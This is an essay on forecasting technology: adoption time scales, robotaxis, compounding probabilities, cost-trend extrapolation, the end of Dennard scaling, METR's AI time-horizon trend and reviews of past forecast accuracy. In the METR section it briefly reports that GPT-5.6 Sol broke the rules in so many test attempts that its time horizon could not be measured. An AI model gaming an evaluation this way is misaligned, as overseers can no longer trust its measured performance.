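The strongest evidence against him comes from robots that fold cloth without a sense of touch. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots had folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption in a home that was new to it. The robot used cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. It learned from people who steered robots through the task, then improved through its own practice and human corrections. If touch were essential to handling soft objects, the robot should not have done nearly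 so well.

The result comes from the company that makes the robot, and it doesn't fully answer Brooks's argument. Steering a robot produces much richer training data than filming hands, and the robot also learns from its own practice what happens when a grip fails. Folding with two grippers also needs less finger control than many household jobs. The result still weakens any general claim that robots need human-like touch before they can do useful work with cloth. A better test of Brooks's view would be a task that people do badly with numb fingers, such as striking a match or fastening a small button.

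## Why errors add up between a first demonstration and everyday use

A robot that folds a stranger's laundry for two hours is still a long way from everyday use. Someone has to turn it into a machine that households can afford, and millions of people have to buy it before it can change how much housework people do. Anyone who predicts that robots will transform housework by 2036 assumes success at both of these stages.

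### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people who confuse the speed of one stage with the speed of another. His first time scale is research, in which he thinks a new idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. After that, major improvements on the same idea often appear every six months or so.

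His second time scale is hype, which moves fastest. In mid-2025 Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement he saw on a bus was about agents.

The third time scale is for deployment, from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption. Brooks puts this at twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware, which needs raw materials and supply chains. Bell Labs began work on the Unix operating system in 1969, and programmers started a free version, Linux, in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt Linux until 2012. The last time scale is for reshaping the economy, which Brooks says took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale for each of domestic electricity, commercial air travel and container shipping.

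Brooks is probably right that people see improvements every six months and expect adoption to be just as quick, but his estimates of how long adoption takes are easier to dispute. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) gives sales figures for several technologies that spread much faster. Smartphone sales reached $400 billion in 2015, eight years after the first iPhone. Sales of cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the internet, reached $175 billion nine years after Amazon started selling it. Tablet sales reached $60 billion in five years, although tablets are hardware, which Brooks expects to spread slowly.

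How long a technology takes to spread depends partly on when you start counting. Funk starts when it goes on sale in the form that eventually succeeds. By that method the smartwatch took off within a few years of the Pebble, but counting from the Ruputer it took about seventeen. Forecasters don't have the hindsight this method needs. In 2007 they could not be sure that the iPhone wasn't another false start. Still, Brooks starts counting from a solidly engineered product. The iPhone was surely one, and most American adults had a smartphone eight years later, so twenty years can't be the minimum for every technology.

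Smartphones may have spread quickly because mobile networks and phone shops already existed. Brooks makes a similar point about electric cars and reusable rockets in IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*. Both drew on decades of earlier work and on existing infrastructure, so he thinks people could estimate their chances of success with some confidence, which they can't do for completely new ideas.

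A reader of the 2026 essay asked whether these cycles are getting shorter, perhaps to ten years for generative AI. Brooks replied that the reader was mistakenly thinking "this time is different", as people had in all of his examples. The warning is fair, but Brooks chose the examples, and a handful of slow technologies can't show whether adoption is speeding up on average.

### The self-driving car from 1987 to 2026

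The self-driving car fits Brooks's durations better. In 1987 he attended a talk by the engineer Ernst Dickmanns, who showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. Many people only started to think of such cars as practical twenty years later, with DARPA's Urban Challenge of 2007. In 2012 Brooks rode in one of Google's cars onto a Californian freeway and safely back to the office.

In September of that year Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that self-driving cars would be a reality for "ordinary people" in less than five years. He also imagined cars that dropped their owners at work and then parked themselves, so that office car parks would disappear. In a few sentences he had moved from a working demonstration to a change in society. Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) includes his forecast in a list of 81, most for "five to 10 years" ahead, and says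 that many forecasters seem to confuse inventing a device with its widespread adoption.

Brin's deadline passed in 2017. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Ordinary people could ride in a self-driving car about five years later than he had said, in a taxi instead of their own car.

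Two forecasts on Slate's list were more cautious than Brin's, allowing more time and claiming less, and they did better. In November 2015 Eric Garcetti, then the mayor of Los Angeles, said that people would start to see autonomous cars in five to ten years. Waymo opened in his city about nine years later. In August 2016 the website Digital Trends predicted fully driverless ride-hailing in five to ten years, and even then probably only in larger cities, which is close to what happened. Slate chose its examples to illustrate a cliché, so they don't show how often cautious forecasts succeed.

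The taxis also need more human help than most people had expected. In a post from July 2026, Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents answer calls from passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks thinks this is a watered-down version of what companies promised, although nobody sits at the wheel and most riders would call the cars driverless. Waymo has to pay for these helpers and for empty journeys, which makes the next stage, an affordable product, harder to reach. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drive in California are without a passenger.

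Robotaxi use is growing quickly from a low level. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By November it was operating in 15 American cities. But Uber provides more than a million rides an hour worldwide, according to figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, so it takes Uber about half an hour to provide as many rides as Waymo does in a week.

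The number of cars a company is licensed to run is also a poor guide to how many it has on the road. Brooks writes that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that put the fleet there at a little over 1,200, and Waymo's ten largest city fleets together at about 3,600.

Many things could still slow this growth. Lyft's finance chief says in Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that robotaxis will take "a long time" to scale up. He cites hardware, regulation, day-to-day operations and a public backlash against AI over data centres and lost jobs. Of these, only hardware is mainly an engineering problem. The Los Angeles Times reports that some officials in San Diego have asked the state for more say over where the taxis can go. According to Brooks, Waymo also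 pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Brooks had seen Dickmanns's car on a motorway 39 years earlier.

It is too early to judge the effect of autonomous cars on cities. Garcetti expected them to dramatically reduce the number of cars on the road at peak times. The miles that autonomous taxis drive empty are a reason to doubt this, because an empty taxi takes up as much road as a full one.

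### Where other technologies stopped

Many technologies fail at stages that Waymo's cars have already passed. Some never work well enough to sell. Brooks reports that every company set up to commercialise the Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed, has shut down. Others work but cost too much. In 2017 Slate counted virtual reality as having arrived as predicted, but a headset cost about $360, which most people could not afford.

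MIT Technology Review's *The Top Technology Failures of 2014* (2014) suggests that technologies typically fail because too few people adopt them. That year's causes included Supreme Court decisions and public opinion, which an engineer could hardly have predicted from a prototype.

A technology can also work as planned and still lose to a rival that does the same job. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* gives the example of gallium arsenide, a material once expected to compete with silicon in computer chips. It was expensive, and silicon chips kept getting cheaper, so computer buyers had little reason to switch. Gallium arsenide later became important in high-speed chips for mobile phones. Forecasting its use in computers required predicting how fast silicon would improve, as well as understanding gallium arsenide.

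### Five steps and five routes

Suppose that a product will succeed only if five things happen. For a self-driving car, engineers have to make it safe in ordinary traffic, the manufacturer has to bring down the price, regulators have to allow it, the public has to trust it, and no rival can take the market first. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

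A forecaster can be fairly confident about every step and still have good reason to bet against the product.

Suppose five companies are trying to provide driverless rides, and the forecast comes true if any one of them succeeds. If each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

The steps and routes are rarely independent. If a car drives very well, regulators are more likely to approve it and passengers to trust it, so success at one step makes the others more likely to succeed. The companies' chances are linked too, since one terrible accident could lead a government to ban all of their cars.

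For example, suppose there is an even chance that conditions will be favourable, perhaps because sensors become cheap. Each of the five steps has a 95% chance of success in favourable conditions and 65% in unfavourable ones, which still averages 80%. The chance that all five succeed is then (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) ÷ 2, or about 44%. If each of the five companies has a 35% chance in favourable conditions and 5% in unfavourable ones, the average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 56%. With perfect correlation, all five steps or companies succeed or fail together.

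| | All five steps work (80% each) | At least one of five routes works (20% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 67% |
| Partly correlated, as above | 44% | 56% |
| Perfectly correlated | 80% | 20% |

Outcomes can also be negatively correlated. If five companies compete for a market with room for exactly one winner, and each has a 20% chance, one of them will win, but any forecast that names the winner will probably be wrong.

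If a forecaster estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, the estimates already account for any correlation between steps. Five steps at 80% each then give a 33% chance that all of them succeed, whether or not they are linked. Forecasters therefore need to know whether the probabilities they are multiplying were estimated this way. They also need to check that every step is necessary, because adding steps can make any forecast look hopeless, with ten steps at 80% giving only 11%.

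Errors about dates add up in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster expects five stages to take two years each, with a typical error of one year per stage. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical error for the full ten years is √5 years, or about 2.2. If a single cause, such as a shortage of money, delays every stage, the typical error is five years.

### Big trends and named products

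A named product is harder to forecast than a broad capability because the product is only one way of achieving the capability. If Waymo succeeds, driverless taxis exist, but they could also exist if Waymo failed and a rival succeeded. The broader claim is therefore at least as probable as the narrower one, however the companies' outcomes are correlated. Suppose five companies each face five steps like those above. If all the steps are independent, both within and across companies, each company has a 33% chance of succeeding and the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. If the companies all succeed or fail together, both figures are 33%.

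In an example from Slate's list, Stuart Skorman predicted in 1997 that film fans would download films instantly to their televisions or computers within five to ten years. That forecast was fairly good, but *Wired*, which reported it, added that readers could bet on Reel.com being one of the first to offer the service, and it was not.

MIT Technology Review has published a list of ten promising technologies almost every year since 2001. Its *Editor's letter* (2020) looked back at the 2010 list and concluded that over the years the magazine had been good at predicting big trends, such as data mining and natural-language processing, but "not so great at specific products". The 2010 list included mobile phones with hologram-style 3D displays, electronic implants that dissolve after use and microbes that make diesel from carbon dioxide. The magazine said at the time that its ten technologies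 were leaving the laboratory and entering the market, so they had already passed stages that many inventions never reach.

A single product can need many steps to succeed. According to the announcement in New Atlas, the microbes could let biofuels compete with fossil fuels on both cost and scale. For that to happen, the microbes had to produce fuel reliably in large quantities, and the fuel had to sell for less than fossil fuels, whose price changes constantly. Another item on the list, "social TV", was supposed to let people discuss programmes with friends online while watching. People did end up doing this, but on Twitter rather than through the product the magazine predicted.

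The list in MIT Technology Review's (2013) press release included three claims of very different breadth. Baxter was a single model of factory robot, made by a company that Brooks had co-founded and that closed in 2018. "Smart watches" covered every manufacturer's products, and the category succeeded although Pebble did not last. "Deep learning" was a general method for training neural networks, which researchers have since used for many purposes that nobody had to name in advance.

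The editor's verdict is a short self-assessment without a scoring rule, and forecasts of big trends are easier to count as successes because it is hard to say what would make them wrong. When Funk checked the magazine's 40 choices from 2001 to 2005, he left out seven, including "universal translation", because they were too vague to match with market figures. Only four of the 40 had sales above $10 billion about a decade later. Natural-language processing, one of the editor's successes, was in the $1 billion to $5 billion range. It would look far more important today, as the basis of chatbots, so even a good choice can seem unimpressive after ten years.

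Funk draws a different lesson from the list. He thinks the magazine relied too much on university researchers and chose topics that sound like academic disciplines, such as glycomics, the study of sugars in living things. It missed products like smartphones and tablets, which became possible as processors, memory and displays improved. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because even a whole field like glycomics may have few ways to produce a large market. By contrast, laptops, phones and tablets could each have fulfilled a prediction that people would use the internet away from their desks.

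### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, is usually credited with the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The slides for Brooks's talk *Robotics* credit a similar remark to Arthur C. Clarke. A plausible explanation is that people overlook the years of engineering and selling that follow a demonstration, and when these prove slow, they lose interest before the technology has had time to spread.

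Brooks applies the idea to self-driving cars in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*. He makes fun of a report that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo, which was about one taxi making four round trips a day on a fixed route with a person in the driver's seat. But he expects driverless cars to transform cities eventually, as ordinary cars did. Brin was too optimistic about the short run, but it is too early to know whether people in 2012 underestimated the long run.

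Other cases fit the law less well. Smartphones had their largest effects sooner than many people expected. Funk notes that they never appeared on MIT Technology Review's lists as a breakthrough in their own right, and eight years after the iPhone they were a $400 billion market. People overestimated the Hyperloop at first, as the law predicts, but it has had no long-run success for them to underestimate. The law sounds right partly because people apply it to technologies that eventually succeeded.

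These examples for and against Amara's claim are all anecdotes. A proper test would need numerical forecasts, made at the same time for several dates, for technologies that failed as well as ones that succeeded. If Amara was right, most forecasts for near dates should be too high and most for distant dates too low. Someone would also have to decide beforehand where the short run ends. Ten years is early in a technology's life by Brooks's durations, but it was long enough for the smartphone to go from a new product to one that most American adults owned.

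## Extrapolating measured trends over ten years

*Trend extrapolation*, or forecasting by continuing a measured rate of change, is the easiest way to produce the numerical forecasts needed to test Amara's law. Reviewers of old forecasts tend to rate this method above expert opinion, and they tend to rate forecasts about computing above most others. The best-known example of trend extrapolation is Moore's law, the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, usually stated as every two years.

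The cost of a technology often follows a similar pattern, falling by roughly the same percentage each year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how reliable forecasts based on such trends would have been in the past.

### Thousands of forecasts about the past

Farmer and Lafond started with cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. About three quarters of the remaining 53 were chemicals and metals such as polystyrene and aluminium.

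They used a method called hindcasting, in which a researcher pretends to be at a past date and forecasts what came next. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of costs, which gave them five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in each later year for which they had data. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process. This gave them 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

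Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y* is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + μ + *n*

The drift μ is the average yearly change, so a drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The random shock *n* has a standard deviation of *K*, the technology's yearly volatility.

In this model, shocks are permanent. Suppose a shortage of raw materials pushes the price of solar panels 20% above its trend. A forecaster who fits a line through all past prices expects the price to return to that line, while a random walk forecast starts from the new, higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

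Even if the model is right, the forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive each year, and over a horizon of τ years they add τ*K*² to the variance of the error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past changes. That estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake for τ years, which adds τ²*K*²/*m*. Together these give

variance of the error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

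The second term is larger than the first whenever the horizon is longer than the history.

In the hindcasts, the average squared error grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but it was about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good year for a technology tends to follow another good year. They made each shock depend partly on the previous one, with a strength θ, which changes the formula to

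variance of the error = *K*² × *A*\* ÷ (1 + θ²), where *A*\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²)(τ + τ²/*m*)

If θ is zero, this is the same as the simpler formula. Farmer and Lafond set θ at 0.63 because that value best matched the errors they had observed.

The autocorrelation measured directly in the cost histories averaged only about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. The higher value needed to match the errors may therefore be making up for something else, such as trends that changed speed. But that one value was enough to match them at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years.

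The selection of technologies is a bigger reason for caution. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs were not falling, and they judged this from each technology's full history. A forecaster partway through that history could not have known which ones to leave out. The hindcasts therefore measure how well trends continue among technologies that did improve.

### A ten-year forecast in numbers

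Suppose a forecaster has 15 years of data on a technology with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar panels. The central forecast is that the logarithm of the cost will change by 10 × −0.10 = −1 over ten years, which would bring the cost to e⁻¹, or 37%, of today's.

Without the correction for autocorrelation, the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/15), or about 0.61, so the range within one standard deviation is 20% to 68% of today's cost. With the correction, the standard deviation is 0.82 and the range is 16% to 83%. About two thirds of outcomes should fall within this range, and there is about a one in nine chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does today.

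| Years ahead | Central forecast (% of today's cost) | Range without correction | Range with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 41–89% | 37–101% |
| 10 | 37% | 20–68% | 16–83% |
| 20 | 14% | 5–38% | 3–54% |

The trend lowers the logarithm of the cost by 0.10 a year, so this error of 0.61 equals about six years of progress. A buyer who expects a certain price in 2036 might reasonably see it in 2030 or 2042. With the correction, the error is about eight years.

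The error in years is the error in the logarithm divided by the drift, so a faster trend gives a more precise date if volatility stays the same. Transistors got about 39% cheaper each year, with a volatility of 0.24, so the same calculation gives an error of 2.6 years instead of eight.

But technologies that improve faster are usually more volatile too. Farmer and Lafond found that, on average, volatility (*K*) was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. If so, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.50 a year reduces the error in the date only from about five years to just over four. DNA sequencing improved even faster than transistors, but so unevenly that its dates would be harder to forecast than those for acrylic fibre, which got only about 10% cheaper each year.

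Some forecasters extrapolate from production instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The two methods perform about equally well in practice, although Wright's law seems more sensible because factories learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods on the same technologies and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size. Using both therefore gives a forecaster little protection against a surprise.

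### Trends against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared trend forecasts with expert forecasts. They took six energy technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and actual costs, applied four trend methods to the data available at various past dates, and checked all the forecasts against 2019 costs. The longest horizon was ten years.

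The trend methods did better. Their ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and their central forecasts were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts usually gave narrower ranges, so they seem to have been overconfident as well as less accurate. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that experts' ranges often miss the true value.

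For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than the central forecasts from both the experts and the trend methods. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind costs had recently fallen two to four times as fast, relative to growth in capacity, as they had over the long run.

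Experts may also be reluctant to forecast a large fall in cost, even when the trend points to one. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, although the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. But experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

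These results come from one period and from technologies that benefited from many of the same policies, so they are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that trend methods beat experts in general.

### How a trend can break

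For about 30 years, each new generation of computer chips was faster as well as smaller because of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to *CV*²*F*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *F* is the frequency at which it switches.

Suppose engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in every direction and lower its voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4, so each switch takes about 2.7 times less energy. The smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often and use half as much power. Twice as many transistors fit on the chip, so the whole chip runs 40% faster on the same power.

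This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. A transistor needs a certain minimum voltage to switch, and small transistors leak current even when they are off. According to slides by Keast (2006) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, lowering the voltage from five volts to one had by itself reduced power 25-fold, but the industry expected only one more halving over the next 15 years. Without lower voltages, faster chips would overheat. Course slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis describe a "power wall" that has kept most processors at around 4 gigahertz since 2006.

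Chip companies did not foresee this in their shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. In the 2001 edition, they forecast clock speeds of 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016 (tables reproduced in Kahng, 2002). An Intel desktop processor announced in June 2014 ran at 4 GHz, only slightly faster than one from 2004, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

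The same kind of forecast had worked over a shorter horizon. According to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, the 1999 edition of the roadmap had predicted 2.1 GHz for 2001, which manufacturers were reaching, and 3.5 GHz for 2004, which turned out slightly too low. Anyone who checked the forecasts in 2004 would have concluded that the trend was continuing.

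Some people saw the problem coming. A 2003 article in ACM Queue calculated that chips would need a prohibitive amount of power if engineers blindly followed the trend. The programmer Dan Luu recalls that lecturers discussed the end of Dennard scaling in undergraduate classes while Kurzweil was predicting that computers would improve faster and faster. Luu criticizes Kurzweil for looking at the shape of the curve and ignoring the mechanism behind it.

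This is good advice, but knowing the mechanism doesn't necessarily tell a forecaster when the trend will end. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review of the old roadmaps, concludes that engineers knew about the physical limits long before they mattered but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around them. The 2001 roadmap warned that a "Red Brick Wall" might block further scaling as early as 2003, but it also forecast clock speeds of 28.8 GHz for 2016.

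The trends in computing also did not all stop at the same time. The 2004 Intel chip had about 125 million transistors and the 2014 chip about 1.4 billion, so the number doubled roughly every three years while clock speed barely changed. A forecaster in 2004 who correctly predicted better chips could still have been badly wrong by predicting faster clocks.

### Cheaper parts and unknown products

A forecaster can predict the prices of parts accurately and still not know what people will build with them. Using the rate Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, a forecaster in 2005 would have expected the price of one to fall by more than 99% by 2015. That would have been useful to a chip designer, but the same transistors could go into a games console, a hearing aid or a watch. The forecaster couldn't have picked out the Pebble from the trend in memory prices either, because it had no more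 memory than the Ruputer.

Extrapolation also needs past data, which a new kind of product doesn't have, so some researchers borrow trends from similar products. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much its design must change from site to site. Researchers then use the past experience rates of technologies with similar ratings. This brings back the problem of choosing a reference class, though experts may judge complexity better than they judge future costs.

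Adoption is harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond note that solar energy grew by 42.5% a year between 1983 and 2013, and that at that rate it would provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They present this projection as an illustration and warn that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. By the time Gambhir spoke to Quartz, solar and wind power had become cheaper than experts had forecast, but adoption had lagged because of politics and opposition from established energy companies.

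### METR's time horizon

The most widely discussed trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks a system can do, which it calls the system's "time horizon". The term is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then gives an AI system six attempts at each of over a hundred such tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the system itself usually finishes much sooner.

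In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the slower rate gives about 13-fold growth and the faster rate about 300-fold growth.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By February 2028, a system could do tasks of about four working weeks at the slower rate, or nearly two working years at the faster rate. After ten years, the tasks would take one person more than 2,000 years at the slower rate and more than ten billion years at the faster rate. People should not extend either line that far, if only because nobody could set such a task or check the result.

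The choice between the two rates affects the predicted date for a given task length less than the predicted task length at a given date. Starting from tasks of 12 hours, a system would reach tasks of one working month after about 11 months at the faster rate and about two years at the slower one. Someone planning for such systems might find a 13-month difference manageable.

It's hard to decide which rate to use. The errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts shrank as they used more past data, which is a reason to use a long history. In their simple formula, a ten-year forecast from two years of data has an error about 60% larger than one from seven years, for the same volatility. But the formula assumes that the true rate is constant. If AI development really sped up in 2024, including five years of older data will make the forecast too slow. Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of goods on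 sale, and nobody knows whether scores on a set of tests behave in the same way.

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from five hours to 66. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one would take 11 months at the faster rate of progress and two years at the slower one. The system solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the researchers had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

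METR now calls any time horizon measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about that level in May 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that broke the rules count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither figure robust.

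METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It sees no sign of the slowdown that would suggest an S-shaped curve. But METR also points out that the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Data on processor clock speeds from before 2004 were similarly unreliable for estimating where speeds would level off.

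### Other measures of AI progress

Other measures of AI show different trends. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested systems on 43 sets of questions without letting them work through the problem in writing first. Under these conditions, the best systems had a time horizon of about three minutes, which had doubled roughly every year since 2019. That is fourfold growth in two years, compared with 13-fold or 300-fold on METR's tasks.

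METR also tried to measure value for money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is better value. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI systems had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so humans were still better value on all but fairly small budgets.

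In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's trend greatly overstates progress on real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of OpenAI research tasks that AI systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and that systems do worse on messier work. Naam's comparison covers only four months at one company, but it is closer to what an employer would want to know.

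METR's newest report, published in November 2026, draws on nearly three months of access to Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's systems were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

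If that is right, the rate of progress depends partly on progress already made, and extending a constant rate will give dates that are too late. But the evidence is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published version. The main index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement. METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the results from public systems alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased systems rule that out.

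METR also looked for anything that might stop the trend, as the power wall stopped clock speeds from rising. It found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. However, its researchers changed their minds about these obstacles several times while investigating them and had little confidence in the conclusion. The conclusion also covers only the first year of a ten-year forecast.

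## How often past technology forecasts came true

Farmer and Lafond could test thousands of trend forecasts because they generated the forecasts themselves from old price records. Forecasts that people published in books and reports are harder to test, because someone has to find them, decide what each one meant and work out whether it happened. A few researchers have done this, and the hit rates they found range from 14% to more than 75%. Much of that difference comes from their scoring rules.

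### Six reviews of old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with technical expertise did only slightly better than others, if at all, and specialists did no better than anyone else on their own subject. Predictions of change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions that things would stay the same.

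Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", and about 45% met that standard. The panel gave some of its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

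Two of the reviews come from one American consultancy, Bryce Space and Technology. In the first, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) analysed 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones.

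Muehlhauser commissioned the second review, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which covers only horizons of ten years or more and includes forecasts about population, the economy and the environment. It uses the same 30% rule. The team found 761 assessable forecasts in 16 documents from 1964 to 2000 and established what had happened for 435 of them. Of those 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded.

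Kott and Perconti also reviewed 81 forecasts about the technology of land warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, mostly from the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army rated how true each forecast was, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

The last review covers the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because he wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for predicting it correctly. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to search their essays, books and interviews and ignore their fiction. Arb went through 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and paid contractors to score the predictions. The figures below are for predictions at least 30 years ahead and leave out those Arb marked as ambiguous.

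| Horizon | Review | Forecasts | Judges | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | Fye and colleagues | Technology | Consultancy staff | 38–39% |
| 10 years | Mullins | 47, various subjects | Consultancy staff | 34% |
| Over 10 years | Fye and colleagues | Technology | Consultancy staff | 14% |
| 11–20 years | Mullins | 128, various subjects | Consultancy staff | 33% |
| Over 20 years | Mullins | 260, various subjects | Consultancy staff | 36% |
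| 20–30 years | Kott and Perconti | 81, military technology | Ten Army scientists | 76% |
| 30 years or more | Arb Research | Asimov 52, Clarke 277, Heinlein 60 | Paid contractors | 44%, 47%, 32% |
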